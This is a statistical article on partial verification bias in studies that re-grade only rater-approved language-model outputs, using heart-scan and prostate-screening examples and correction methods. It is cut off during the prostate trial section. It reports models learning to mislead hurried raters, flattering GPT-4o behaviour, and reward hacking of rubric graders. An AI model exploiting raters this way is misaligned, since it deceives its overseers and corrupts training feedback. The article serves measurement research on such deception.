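# Partial verification bias when only rater-approved model outputs are re-graded

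## What re-grading only the approved outputs can and cannot show

Partial verification bias is an error in measuring a test's accuracy. It arises when the test's result determines which cases get a second, better check, and the analysis treats the checked cases as if they were all the cases. In the standard example, from medicine, only patients whose scans look suspicious have a biopsy, so nobody finds out how many of the clear scans missed a tumour. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, traces the older name "work-up bias" to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, and "verification bias" to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

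The same error can affect studies of whether language models learn to fool the people who rate them. In these studies, ordinary raters, often short of time, approve or reject each model output. Experts then re-grade some outputs more carefully, and researchers treat the experts' grades as correct. If the experts see only approved outputs, they can find wrong approvals, but researchers can't tell how many rejected outputs were good.

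### Why researchers start with the approvals

Raters' verdicts matter because developers train on them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method of that name (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of its outputs and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. The judgements are mostly comparisons between answers, though many products also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lambert points out that the winner of a comparison is often just better than the alternative, not correct.

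OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which training on user feedback may have done harm. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as an extra reward. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this behaviour, but the company noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

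A model gets the same reward for an approved output whether the output is correct or only looks correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, attribute this danger to the cost of careful grading. Grades from experts with no time limit are close to the truth but cost too much to collect at the scale of training, so developers rely on hurried raters, who overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive or long. Training on those grades can raise approval without raising correctness. When training makes raters approve more of a model's wrong outputs, the model has learned to exploit the raters.

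An output that fools a rater is by definition both approved and wrong, so it makes sense to spend scarce expert time on the approved outputs rather than the rejected ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) takes this approach to using AI for scientific discovery. A language model judges candidate solutions to a problem, and only those that pass go on to human experts.

Medical researchers have the same habit, for some additional reasons. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, observe that a doctor has nothing to biopsy when the scan shows no lesion, and that it would be unethical to subject low-risk patients to a dangerous procedure just to confirm a negative result. Another reason is cost. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification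 Bias*, write about algorithms that search electronic health records (EHR) for patients with a given condition. The condition is usually rare, so investigators can afford to read the chart of every patient the algorithm flags, but they often read only some of the other charts, or none.

### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 model outputs, 600 are good and 400 are wrong. Raters approve 540 of the good ones and 120 of the wrong ones.

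| | Good output | Wrong output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| Rejected | 60 | 280 | 340 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, and the false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that they reject. Medical statistics uses the complements of these rates, called specificity and sensitivity respectively. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability of a positive result when the disease is present and specificity as the probability of a negative result when it is absent. Here, an approval corresponds to a positive test and a good output to a patient with the disease, because raters look for good work as tests look for disease.

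| Measure | Calculation | Value | Medical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 120 / 400 | 30% | 1 − specificity |
| False-negative rate | 60 / 600 | 10% | 1 − sensitivity |
| Wrong share of approvals | 120 / 660 | 18.2% | 1 − positive predictive value |
| Approved-and-wrong rate | 120 / 1,000 | 12% | false referral probability |
| Base rate of wrong outputs | 400 / 1,000 | 40% | 1 − prevalence |

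Three of these measures have the same 120 outputs on top, and it is easy to mistake one for another. Only the false-positive rate describes how easily a wrong output gets past the raters. The wrong share of approvals mixes that with how many wrong outputs there were to begin with. If *w* is the base rate of wrong outputs, FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, then

wrong share of approvals = *w* × FPR / [*w* × FPR + (1 − *w*) × (1 − FNR)].

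Suppose the same raters grade 1,000 outputs on a harder task, where 600 are wrong and 400 are good. They still approve 30% of the wrong outputs (180) and 90% of the good ones (360), so a third of the approved outputs are wrong, up from 18.2%, even though the raters are no easier to fool. Comparing a model before and after training can mislead in the same way if the training also changes how often the model is right.

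In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against an automatic grader that credited each answer for meeting criteria on a checklist. Three stronger models graded the same answers as a reference. The paper's "exploitation rate" is the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three reference models reject. During training on medical questions, it rose from 39% to 65% with a weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. These figures describe how many of the new approvals were wrong, not what fraction of unmet criteria the grader wrongly approved. The paper also lists false-positive and false-negative rates for several candidate graders, but these labels are misleading. For GPT-4o-mini on science questions, the false positives (19.8%), false negatives (4.4%) and agreement with the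 reference (75.8%) add up to 100%. The 19.8% is therefore a share of all criteria, which the table above calls an approved-and-wrong rate. The true false-positive rate, which counts only unmet criteria, must be higher.

All the calculations below, for both medicine and AI, assume that the re-grade is correct. Tang and colleagues make that assumption explicitly for their chart reviews, while Mahmoud and colleagues call their three models a stronger reference, not ground truth. The assumption is a strong one here because an answer polished enough to fool a rater may also fool an expert. If the experts in the example missed one in six of the wrong approvals, they would find 100 instead of 120 and report that 15.2% of approvals were wrong. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that an imperfect reference can raise or lower measured sensitivity and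 specificity, depending partly on whether the two tests tend to err on the same patients.

### How far the unchecked rejections could move the error rates

Suppose experts re-grade only the 660 approved outputs and find that 120 are wrong. This gives an unbiased figure for the share of approvals that are wrong, 18.2%. Because raters saw 1,000 outputs in total, it also gives an unbiased figure for the share of all outputs that were both approved and wrong, 12%.

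Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, calls this design "extreme verification bias" and reaches the same conclusion about what it can and cannot show. In a made-up example, 82 patients have two scans for lung cancer, and the 21 whose scans are both negative get no biopsy. CT, one of the two scans, was positive in 13 patients who turned out not to have cancer, which gives a false referral probability of 13/82, or about 16%. Broemeling shows that this probability equals the false-positive rate multiplied by the share of patients without the disease. That share is unknown because nobody knows which of the 21 have cancer, so the false-positive rate cannot be calculated.

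Error rates calculated from the re-graded cases alone are called complete-case estimates. In the 1,000-output example, all 120 wrong outputs that were re-graded had been approved, so the estimated false-positive rate is 120/120, or 100%. All 540 good outputs that were re-graded had also been approved, so the estimated false-negative rate is 0/540, or 0%. The true rates are 30% and 10%. The estimates do not depend on how accurate the raters are. Excellent raters who approve a single wrong output would get the same 100% and 0% as raters who approve everything.

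Real studies are rarely this blatant, but some do use this design and still report the usual accuracy figures. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (2013) examines three studies of whether police officers can recognise drug use. In two of them, researchers ran toxicology tests only on people who had failed the officers' evaluation, so the resulting sensitivities and specificities are vulnerable to partial verification bias.

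The honest alternative is to work out every answer that fits the counts. Let *g* be the unknown number of good outputs among the 340 rejections. The remaining 340 − *g* rejections are wrong, so there are 120 + 340 − *g* wrong outputs in all and 540 + *g* good ones. Hence

false-positive rate = 120 / (460 − *g*)

false-negative rate = *g* / (540 + *g*)

and *g* can be anything from 0 to 340.

| Good outputs among the 340 rejections | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
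|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.1% | 0% |
| 60 (the truth in the example) | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 170 | 41.4% | 23.9% |
| 278 | 65.9% | 34.0% |
| 340 | 100% | 38.6% |

The re-grades are equally consistent with two extremes. In one, the raters never reject a good output and approve about a quarter of the wrong ones. In the other, they approve every wrong output and reject well over a third of the good ones. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because even with 100,000 outputs in the same proportions, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 26% to 100%. Statistical noise adds further uncertainty.

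Only one quantity is unknown here, so knowing either the false-positive rate or the false-negative rate is enough to calculate the other. If the false-positive rate were known from another source to be 30%, there would be 120/0.30 = 400 wrong outputs and therefore 600 good ones. The rejections would then include 60 good outputs, for a false-negative rate of 10%. Both rates could also be calculated from the base rate of wrong outputs. Arifin and Yusof describe a Bayesian method, developed by Hajivandi and colleagues, for studies that leave every negative result unchecked, and the one quantity it has to estimate is disease prevalence. In the example, the re-grades show only that the base rate of wrong outputs is between 12% and 46%, and narrowing that range requires information from outside the re-grades.

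Kosinski and Barnhart (2003) introduced such bounds in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* for the general case, in which some positives and some negatives go unchecked. They called the set of all sensitivity and specificity values consistent with the data the "test ignorance region". With two unknown counts, the region is an area on a graph. When every approval is re-graded and no rejection is, the region is a curve, and the table above lists points along it. The complete-case estimates are not on that curve, because a false-positive rate of 100% requires all 340 rejections to be good and a false-negative rate of 0% requires none of them to be. Alonzo also found complete-case estimates outside the region in data from a heart-scan study, so the problem occurs in less extreme designs too.

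Raters in the example approve at least 26% of wrong outputs, whatever the rejections contain, so a study could report that lower bound with confidence. The upper bound is uninformative because it is 100% whenever experts find any wrong approvals.

The upper limit falls if we make the modest assumption that a rejected output is no more likely to be good than an approved one. This means the raters do at least as well as someone who approves 66% of outputs at random. Then *g* cannot exceed 278, and the false-positive rate cannot exceed the overall approval rate of 66%. The assumption fails if a model has become so persuasive that raters approve its wrong answers more often than its right ones, which is the possibility such a study would want to test.

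Otherwise, someone has to review some of the rejected outputs. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) had the reverse problem. Its human audit covered only medical claims that an automatic verifier had flagged as false, so it "cannot estimate" how many incorrect claims the verifier had accepted. To address this, a clinical expert reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts.

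### When experts re-grade a few of the rejections

Re-grading some rejections as well avoids the absurd error rates of 100% and 0%, but the estimates stay biased if the analyst simply pools all the graded outputs. Suppose experts re-grade all 660 approvals and a random 34 of the 340 rejections. On average, those 34 contain 6 good outputs and 28 wrong ones. The pooled data then contain 120 approvals among 148 wrong outputs, a false-positive rate of 81%, and 6 rejections among 546 good outputs, a false-negative rate of 1.1%. Real raters might produce rates like these, so they are more likely to mislead than 100% and 0%.

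| Share of rejections that experts re-grade | Complete-case false-positive rate | Complete-case false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 81.1% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 63.2% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 46.2% | 5.3% |
| All | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Leaving out unchecked rejections raises the measured false-positive rate and lowers the measured false-negative rate. The false-positive rate rises because the wrong outputs that raters correctly rejected drop out of the total number of wrong outputs, while the 120 they approved still count. The false-negative rate falls because the good outputs that raters mistakenly rejected are no longer counted as errors. As a result, the raters look far more lenient than they are. A study of exploitation would raise a false alarm, because the model would seem to get nearly everything past its raters, and would miss how much good work they reject.

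Alonzo gives a medical version with a rarer disease. Of 1,000 people, 100 are ill, and a screening test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. Doctors verify all 170 positives but only a tenth of the 830 negatives. Calculated from the verified group alone, sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 47%.

Partial verification does not always bias the estimates in this direction. According to De Groot and colleagues, the direction and size of the bias depend on how selective the checking is, how many cases go unchecked, and how the unchecked cases divide between positive and negative results. If experts in the example instead re-grade every rejection and only a tenth of the approvals, the pooled false-positive rate is 4% and the pooled false-negative rate is 53%, which makes the same raters look too strict to be useful.

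In every version so far, re-grading only some of the outputs leaves the share of rejections that are wrong unchanged. It is 82% both among the 34 re-graded rejections, 28 of which are wrong, and among all 340 rejections. The share of approvals that are wrong is also unaffected. Each share is calculated within a single verdict, and as long as an output's chance of being re-graded depends only on its verdict, the re-graded outputs are a fair sample of all outputs with that verdict. The correction that Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983 relies on this.

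De Groot and colleagues note that the predictive values are also wrong once other information about a patient influences who gets the reference test. This can easily happen in re-grading. Suppose the experts look at 34 disputed rejections instead of 34 random ones, and half turn out to be good. Anyone who took them as typical would conclude that 170 of the 340 rejections were good, when the true number is 60, and would put the false-positive rate at 41% and the false-negative rate at 24%.

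## Heart scans: the Begg–Greenes correction and its assumptions

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, examined two medical tests that had disappointed after raising high hopes, the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for infection. They warned that a test can look better than it is unless investigators establish the true diagnosis independently of the test result. That independence is lost when the result determines who gets a definitive diagnosis. Five years later, Begg and Greenes published a correction that uses only counts most studies already have.

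The word "partial" came later. Alonzo explains that it distinguishes this problem from differential verification, in which some patients get a different reference test. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023) lists two more names for partial verification bias, "referral bias" and "ascertainment bias".

Cecil, Kosinski and colleagues (1996), in *The importance of work-up (verification) bias correction*, applied the correction to a heart scan that uses radioactive thallium to look for coronary artery disease. They reviewed 4,354 scan reports from 1986 to 1992 and excluded patients with a known heart attack or an earlier angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries taken through a catheter), which left 2,688 patients. Angiography was the reference test, and a narrowing of more than 50% counted as disease. Only 471 patients had an angiogram within 90 days of the scan. Arifin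 and Yusof give the full counts in their tutorial.

| | Diseased | Healthy | No angiogram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative scan | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Doctors sent 30% of the patients with positive scans for an angiogram but only 3.5% of those with negative scans. Among the 471 patients who had an angiogram, the scan was positive in 195 of the 200 with disease, a sensitivity of 97.5%. It was negative in 39 of the 271 without disease, a specificity of 14.4%. On those figures, the scan almost never misses disease but wrongly flags 86% of healthy patients.

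### Deriving the correction

Write T+ and T− for a positive and a negative scan, and D+ for disease. In this notation, with the bar read as "given", sensitivity is P(T+ | D+). Bayes' theorem expresses it through probabilities that run the other way, from scan to disease:

sensitivity = P(D+ | T+) × P(T+) / [P(D+ | T+) × P(T+) + P(D+ | T−) × P(T−)]

Every patient had a scan, so P(T+) and P(T−) come straight from the totals: 1,423/2,688 and 1,265/2,688. The other two probabilities are harder because doctors know the disease status of checked patients only. Begg and Greenes therefore assumed that the disease data are missing at random. Here this means that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had an angiogram are as likely to be diseased as those who did not. The checked patients then supply the missing probabilities:

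- P(D+ | T+) = 195/427 = 45.7%
- P(D+ | T−) = 5/44 = 11.4%

Applying each share to everyone with that scan result gives 1,423 × 195/427 = 649.85 diseased patients with positive scans and 1,265 × 5/44 = 143.75 with negative scans. Subtracting these from 1,423 and 1,265 gives the number of healthy patients in each group.

| Estimated numbers | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 649.85 | 773.15 | 1,423 |
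| Negative scan | 143.75 | 1,121.25 | 1,265 |
| Total | 793.60 | 1,894.40 | 2,688 |

The corrected sensitivity is 649.85/793.60, or 81.9%, and the corrected specificity is 1,121.25/1,894.40, or 59.2%. In the terms used for raters, the correction raises the estimated false-negative rate from 2.5% to 18.1% and lowers the estimated false-positive rate from 85.6% to 40.8%.

As in the raters' example, the correction does not change the predictive values, because each comes from a single row of the table. Positive scans are still right 45.7% of the time, and negative scans 88.6% of the time.

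### How much depends on five patients

Each of the 44 checked patients with a negative scan represents 28.75 patients in the corrected table. Only five of the 44 had disease. The corrected sensitivity would be 85.0% if four had disease, 79.0% if six did, and 69.3% if ten did. Arifin and Yusof's 95% confidence interval runs from 68.1% to 93.1%, even though the study had 2,688 patients.

The formula for the standard error shows where this uncertainty comes from. Let *n*₁ and *n*₀ be the numbers of positive and negative scans, *s*₁ and *s*₀ the checked patients with disease in each group, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ the checked patients without it. The standard error of the sensitivity, Se, is

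Se × (1 − Se) × √[ *n*/(*n*₀*n*₁) + *r*₁/(*s*₁(*s*₁ + *r*₁)) + *r*₀/(*s*₀(*s*₀ + *r*₀)) ].

For the thallium data, the three terms under the root are 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.1773. The last depends only on the 44 checked negatives and makes up about 98% of the total. A few dozen more angiograms after negative scans would therefore narrow the interval far more than scanning thousands more patients. Having so few checked negatives can also cause problems beyond a wide interval. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008) reports simulations in which the corrections perform poorly when there are few false negatives.

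Specificity is much steadier, with an interval of 55.4% to 62.4%. It depends on the share of negatives who are healthy, which only falls from 89% to 86% when the number of diseased patients rises from five to six.

### Other ways to make the same correction

Doctors rarely choose patients for an angiogram on the scan alone. If they also favour older patients, who are more often ill, the checked positives are no longer typical of all positives. The remedy is to estimate the probability of disease separately for each kind of patient. If *pᵢ* is that probability for patient *i*, given the scan result and recorded characteristics (covariates), then

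sensitivity = (sum of *pᵢ* over patients with positive scans) / (sum of *pᵢ* over all patients).

Begg and Greenes's original method can do this for a few categories, and a later extension by Alonzo and Pepe uses logistic regression, which can also handle continuous measurements such as exact age. When Arifin and Yusof add an indicator for being 60 or older, sensitivity rises from 81.9% to 84.0% and specificity barely changes. The predictive value now falls from 45.7% to 44.4% for positive scans and rises from 88.6% to 90.5% for negative ones. The data also record sex and whether the heart was stressed by exercise or by a drug. Splitting patients by all three characteristics would spread the five diseased negatives over eight groups, so some groups would have none.

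Inverse probability weighting starts from the chance of being checked instead of the chance of disease. Each checked patient counts as 1/*πᵢ* patients, where *πᵢ* is the probability that a patient of that kind gets an angiogram:

sensitivity = (sum of 1/*πᵢ* over checked diseased patients with positive scans) / (sum of 1/*πᵢ* over all checked diseased patients).

A checked patient with a positive scan gets a weight of 1,423/427, or 3.33, and one with a negative scan gets 1,265/44, or 28.75. The sensitivity is then (195 × 3.33) / (195 × 3.33 + 5 × 28.75), which is 81.9% again. The two methods can give different results when covariates are included, because Begg–Greenes depends on a good model of who is ill, while weighting depends on a good model of who gets checked. Weighting is attractive when researchers choose which cases to check, since they then know every *πᵢ*.

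Multiple imputation fills in the missing diagnoses. A model fitted to the checked patients gives each unchecked patient a probability of disease, and the computer draws a diagnosis at random from it. Repeating this produces many completed data sets, each with its own sensitivity and specificity, and the analyst averages the results. The variance of the average is the mean variance within the data sets plus (1 + 1/*M*) times the variance between them, where *M* is the number of data sets. The between-set term reflects uncertainty about the missing diagnoses. With 85 data sets, Arifin and Yusof get a sensitivity of 80.3% and a specificity of 58.7%.

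Harel and Zhou, who proposed this use of imputation in 2006, concluded that it was better than the Begg–Greenes correction. Alonzo recounts that De Groot and colleagues later found computational errors in that work. In their own comparison, both methods gave similar results when the reasons for checking were simple, but they recommended imputation when the reasons were complicated or unknown. Imputation may still be unsafe when the reasons are unrecorded, because the standard version assumes that the diagnoses are missing at random.

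Doubly robust estimation combines a model of disease with a model of checking. It replaces each patient's diagnosis with

*pᵢ* + (*Vᵢ*/*πᵢ*) × (*Dᵢ* − *pᵢ*),

where *Vᵢ* is 1 for a checked patient and 0 for an unchecked one, and *Dᵢ* is 1 for disease and 0 for health. For an unchecked patient, this is just the predicted probability. For a checked patient, the second part adds the prediction's error, weighted up to stand for similar patients whom nobody checked. Sensitivity is the sum of these values over positive scans divided by their sum over all scans. The estimate approaches the truth in large samples if either model is right, which is why Alonzo and Pepe recommend it. If both are wrong, it has no such guarantee.

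The newest variants build an artificial sample as large as the original study. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, calculate the same weights as above, scale them to add up to one, and use them as probabilities for drawing patients from the checked group with replacement. For the thallium data, that would mean 2,688 draws from 471 patients, with each checked negative 8.6 times as likely to be drawn as each checked positive. Arifin and Yusof then calculate sensitivity and specificity in the usual way, repeat the process 1,000 times and average the results. A second version also balances the diseased and healthy groups, which makes sensitivity more precise when disease is rare but invalidates predictive values taken directly from the samples.

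In their simulations, the new methods improved on an older resampling method that drew only as many patients as had been checked. The paper describes the new methods as comparable to the established corrections, but they were usually less precise. With 1,000 patients, 40% of them ill, a true sensitivity of 60% and a true specificity of 90%, the standard error of sensitivity was 3.1 percentage points for both Begg–Greenes and weighting, 4.0 for the new method and 4.8 for the older resampling method. The new methods are convenient because researchers can run any standard analysis on the artificial samples. *PVBcorrect* (Arifin, 2025), a free package for the statistics program R, includes the weighting and resampling methods.

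Arifin and Yusof's resampling paper also covers a study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy. The uncorrected sensitivity was 78.8%, and the corrected estimates all fell between 27.9% and 29.2%. The agreement among the corrected estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the methods use the same 88 biopsies and assume that the other diagnoses are missing at random.

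### When the choice of patients depends on unrecorded facts

A doctor may order an angiogram after a negative scan because the patient looks unwell, has worrying chest pain or has a family history of heart disease. If the records don't show these reasons, patients with negative scans who get an angiogram will be more likely to have heart disease than those who don't, and adjusting for recorded facts can't remove that difference. The diagnoses are then "missing not at random".

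Alonzo's heart-ultrasound example shows how much this could matter. Of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, 80 had a positive ultrasound, and 50 of those had an angiogram. Only 28 of the 407 patients with a negative ultrasound had an angiogram, which found disease in 15. The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that the same proportion of all 407 had disease, which lowers the estimated sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0%. The ultrasound may be that poor. But if doctors chose those 28 patients because something else pointed to heart disease, the corrected estimate is too low.

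In 1993, Zhou extended the correction to cover this possibility. His version needs two ratios, one for each test result. Each ratio, *k*, is the probability that a diseased patient gets checked divided by the probability that a healthy patient with the same result does. Among *s* diseased and *r* healthy checked patients, the diseased are over-represented by a factor of *k*, so the share of all patients with that result who have the disease is

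*s* / (*s* + *k* × *r*).

With *k* = 1 for both results, this is the Begg–Greenes correction. Other values give different answers for the thallium data:

| *k* for positive scans | *k* for negative scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 71.6% | 56.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 89.5% | 60.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 95.4% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 54.3% |

Alonzo writes that Zhou's estimates reduce to those of Begg and Greenes when the two ratios are equal, but the last row shows that equality isn't enough; both ratios have to be 1. The ratios are usually unknown, so Zhou's method uses a range of plausible values and gives a range of estimates.

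Kosinski and Barnhart tried in 2003 to estimate the dependence from the data instead. Their model has three parts: the probability of disease, the probability of a positive scan given disease status, and the probability of being checked given scan result and disease status. Arifin and Yusof fit it to the thallium data without covariates and get a sensitivity of 71.2% and a specificity of 64.4%. The 95% interval for sensitivity, 62.2% to 80.1%, is narrower than the Begg–Greenes interval, which is surprising because the model assumes less.

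The data cannot determine this answer. The model has six unknowns: the prevalence of disease, the sensitivity, the specificity, and three numbers describing how checking depends on the scan and the disease. The table has six counts, but they must add up to 2,688, so only five can vary freely. Infinitely many combinations of the unknowns therefore fit the table equally well.

The fitting procedure nevertheless returns one of them. It starts with a guess at each unchecked patient's probability of disease, fits the three parts of the model, uses the fit to update the guesses, and repeats. In this version of the model, the updates can change how many diseased patients are assigned to the positive and negative scans, but not the total number of diseased patients. The published estimates imply a prevalence of 48.7%, which is exactly the result of counting half of the 2,217 unchecked patients as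 diseased: (200 + 1,108.5)/2,688. The figures of 71.2% and 64.4% therefore appear to come from a starting guess of one half. A starting guess of 26.8% would have given the Begg–Greenes figures of 81.9% and 59.2%, and a guess of 10% would have given about 89% and 54%. The narrow interval is also misleading, because each repetition of the analysis would start from the same guess.

The solution also implies, implausibly, that doctors were consistently worse than chance at choosing whom to investigate. Among patients with positive scans, they would have checked 21% of the diseased and 47% of the healthy, and among those with negative scans, 1.3% of the diseased and 4.4% of the healthy.

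Alonzo notes that models of this type need covariates or several diagnostic tests. Covariates add counts but also unknowns, so the analyst still has to rule out some effects, for instance by assuming that disease changes the odds of being checked by the same factor at every age. When Arifin and Yusof add age, the estimates hardly change, but the interval for sensitivity widens to between 51% and 89%. *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status* (2024) proves that, under mild conditions, the data can determine the parameters of one such model for tests that produce a continuous score. However, according to the paper, the missing diagnoses may make it impossible to check whether the model is right.

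Kosinski and Barnhart write in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* that any such adjustment involves "ultimately uncheckable assumptions". Without any assumption about the 2,217 unchecked patients, the thallium scan's sensitivity could be anywhere from 14% to 99.6% and its specificity from 3% to 84%.

### What the correction needs from a study of raters

For raters, the Begg–Greenes correction has the same form. Let *A* and *R* be the numbers of approved and rejected outputs, *a* the share of re-graded approvals that are good, and *b* the share of re-graded rejections that are good. Then

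false-positive rate = *A*(1 − *a*) / [*A*(1 − *a*) + *R*(1 − *b*)]

false-negative rate = *Rb* / (*Aa* + *Rb*).

When experts re-grade every approval and no rejections, the grades are missing at random, because the raters' recorded verdict alone determines which outputs the experts see. A study with this design would meet the assumption but still be unable to use the correction, since *b* would be 0/0.

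Re-grading only approved outputs violates positivity, the requirement that every kind of output has some chance of being checked. Missing at random allows the analyst to treat re-graded rejections as typical of all rejections, but no rejections are re-graded here. The other methods fail for the same reason. Weighting would give each rejection a weight of 1/0. Doubly robust estimation uses the same weights, along with a model of rejected outputs that nobody can fit. Adding covariates doesn't help, since no rejected output gets a second grade, whatever its length or difficulty. The resampling program would never finish, because it discards any sample that does not contain both verdicts and draws again.

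Some software will still produce estimates. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, raters approved 660, of which 120 were wrong, and rejected 340. An imputation program might drop the verdict from its model because it is the same for every re-graded output. The program would then treat rejected outputs as good at the same rate as approved ones, 82%. It would report a false-positive rate of 66% when the true rate is 30%, and a false-negative rate of 34% when the true rate is 10%.

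A Bayesian program can fill the gap with its prior, the assumption it starts from. In the earlier lung-cancer example, Broemeling enters one diseased and one healthy patient in the empty cells so the program will run. This is harmless there because the quantities of interest don't depend on those cells. If we were calculating raters' error rates, the same two invented cases would amount to guessing that half the rejected outputs are good, which gives a false-positive rate of 41% and a false-negative rate of 24%.

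Re-grading a random sample of rejections solves the problem. When experts re-graded 34 of the 340 rejections and found 6 good ones, simple pooling gave a false-positive rate of 81% and a false-negative rate of 1.1%. The correction instead estimates that 340 × 6/34 = 60 rejections are good and 280 are wrong. This gives a false-positive rate of 120/(120 + 280), or 30%, and a false-negative rate of 60/(540 + 60), or 10%, both correct.

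Real samples won't match the true proportion so neatly. The Begg–Greenes standard errors give a sense of how far off they could be:

| Rejections re-graded | Good ones found | False-positive rate (95% interval) | False-negative rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | cannot be estimated | cannot be estimated |
| 10 | 2 | 31% (23–39%) | 11% (0–24%) |
| 34 | 6 | 30% (25–35%) | 10% (3–17%) |
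| 100 | 18 | 30% (25–35%) | 10% (6–14%) |

Re-grading ten rejections rules out most of the earlier range of 26% to 100% for the false-positive rate, although the formula is only a rough guide with so few. The intervals can extend below 26% because they describe the raters' general tendency, not just their record on these 1,000 outputs. After a few dozen rejections have been re-graded, most of the remaining uncertainty about the false-positive rate comes from the limited number of outputs in the study. More re-grading still improves the estimate of the false-negative rate because, like the thallium scan's sensitivity, it depends on a handful of cases.

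The rejections sent to the experts must be a random sample, or at least one whose selection researchers can fully describe. For the earlier sample of 34 disputed rejections, half of them good, Zhou's ratio is 4.7, meaning a good rejected output was 4.7 times as likely as a wrong one to reach the experts. Using that ratio would recover the correct rates, but researchers can calculate it only if they already know how many of all the rejections are good.

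To test whether training has made a model better at exploiting its raters, researchers need to re-grade a sample of rejected outputs from before training and another from after. Training may change how often rejected outputs are good, so the earlier sample can't replace the later one. With about 1,000 outputs and 34 re-graded rejections each time, the estimated change in the false-positive rate would have a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. Researchers would probably detect a rise from 30% to 40%, but not a rise from 30% to 33%.

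## Prostate cancer screening: corrections when few negatives have been checked

The thallium scan's corrected sensitivity depended on five patients. Studies of prostate cancer screening have sometimes had even fewer, but a later trial took biopsies from thousands of men with normal results, so we can compare a statistical correction with a direct measurement.

Screening relies on a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate cells make and that tumours often release in larger amounts. From the late 1980s, doctors commonly treated a level of up to 4.0 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) as normal. A man with a higher level, or with a suspicious rectal examination, usually had a biopsy, in which a doctor removes small cores of tissue with a needle. Men with lower levels rarely had one, so doctors found few cancers among them, and this made 4.0 look like a safe limit.

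A cancer in a man with a low PSA is much like a good output that raters rejected and no expert re-graded.

### A modelled estimate of the missed cancers

In 2003, Punglia and colleagues tried to estimate how many cancers this practice missed. *Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003) describes their data and method. Between 1995 and 2001, 6,691 men joined a screening study at Washington University in St Louis. Only 705 (11%) had a biopsy, because of a PSA above 2.6 or a suspicious rectal examination. Punglia and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to these 705 men, predicting cancer from PSA, age, race, family history and the examination. They then used it to estimate each of the other men's probability of cancer, as the Begg–Greenes correction does when it includes covariates.

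Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman (2013) give the results for men under 60 in *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer*. At the usual cut-off of 4.1, the correction lowered sensitivity from about 43% to 18% and the false-positive rate from about 22% to 2%. On the corrected figures, this cut-off missed 82% of cancers in these men. Karr reports 65% for men of 60 and over.

For men under 60, the correction also raised the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises a test's performance over all cut-offs, from 0.69 to 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen man with cancer has a higher PSA than a randomly chosen man without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. PSA therefore looked like a much better test, but its cut-off seemed too high, and the researchers suggested that doctors consider lowering it to 2.6.

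The correction assumes that the diagnoses are missing at random once the model includes the recorded variables. Punglia and colleagues conceded that other variables might predict both who had a biopsy and who had cancer. Bradley and colleagues add that the model grouped biopsy uptake into broad categories, which may account for some of the change.

### Biopsies of men with normal results

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which tested a drug against a placebo, enrolled 18,882 healthy men aged 55 or over. They had a PSA test and a rectal examination every year, and doctors recommended a biopsy if the PSA went above 4.0 or the examination was abnormal. After seven years, doctors also recommended a biopsy to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer, whatever his PSA.

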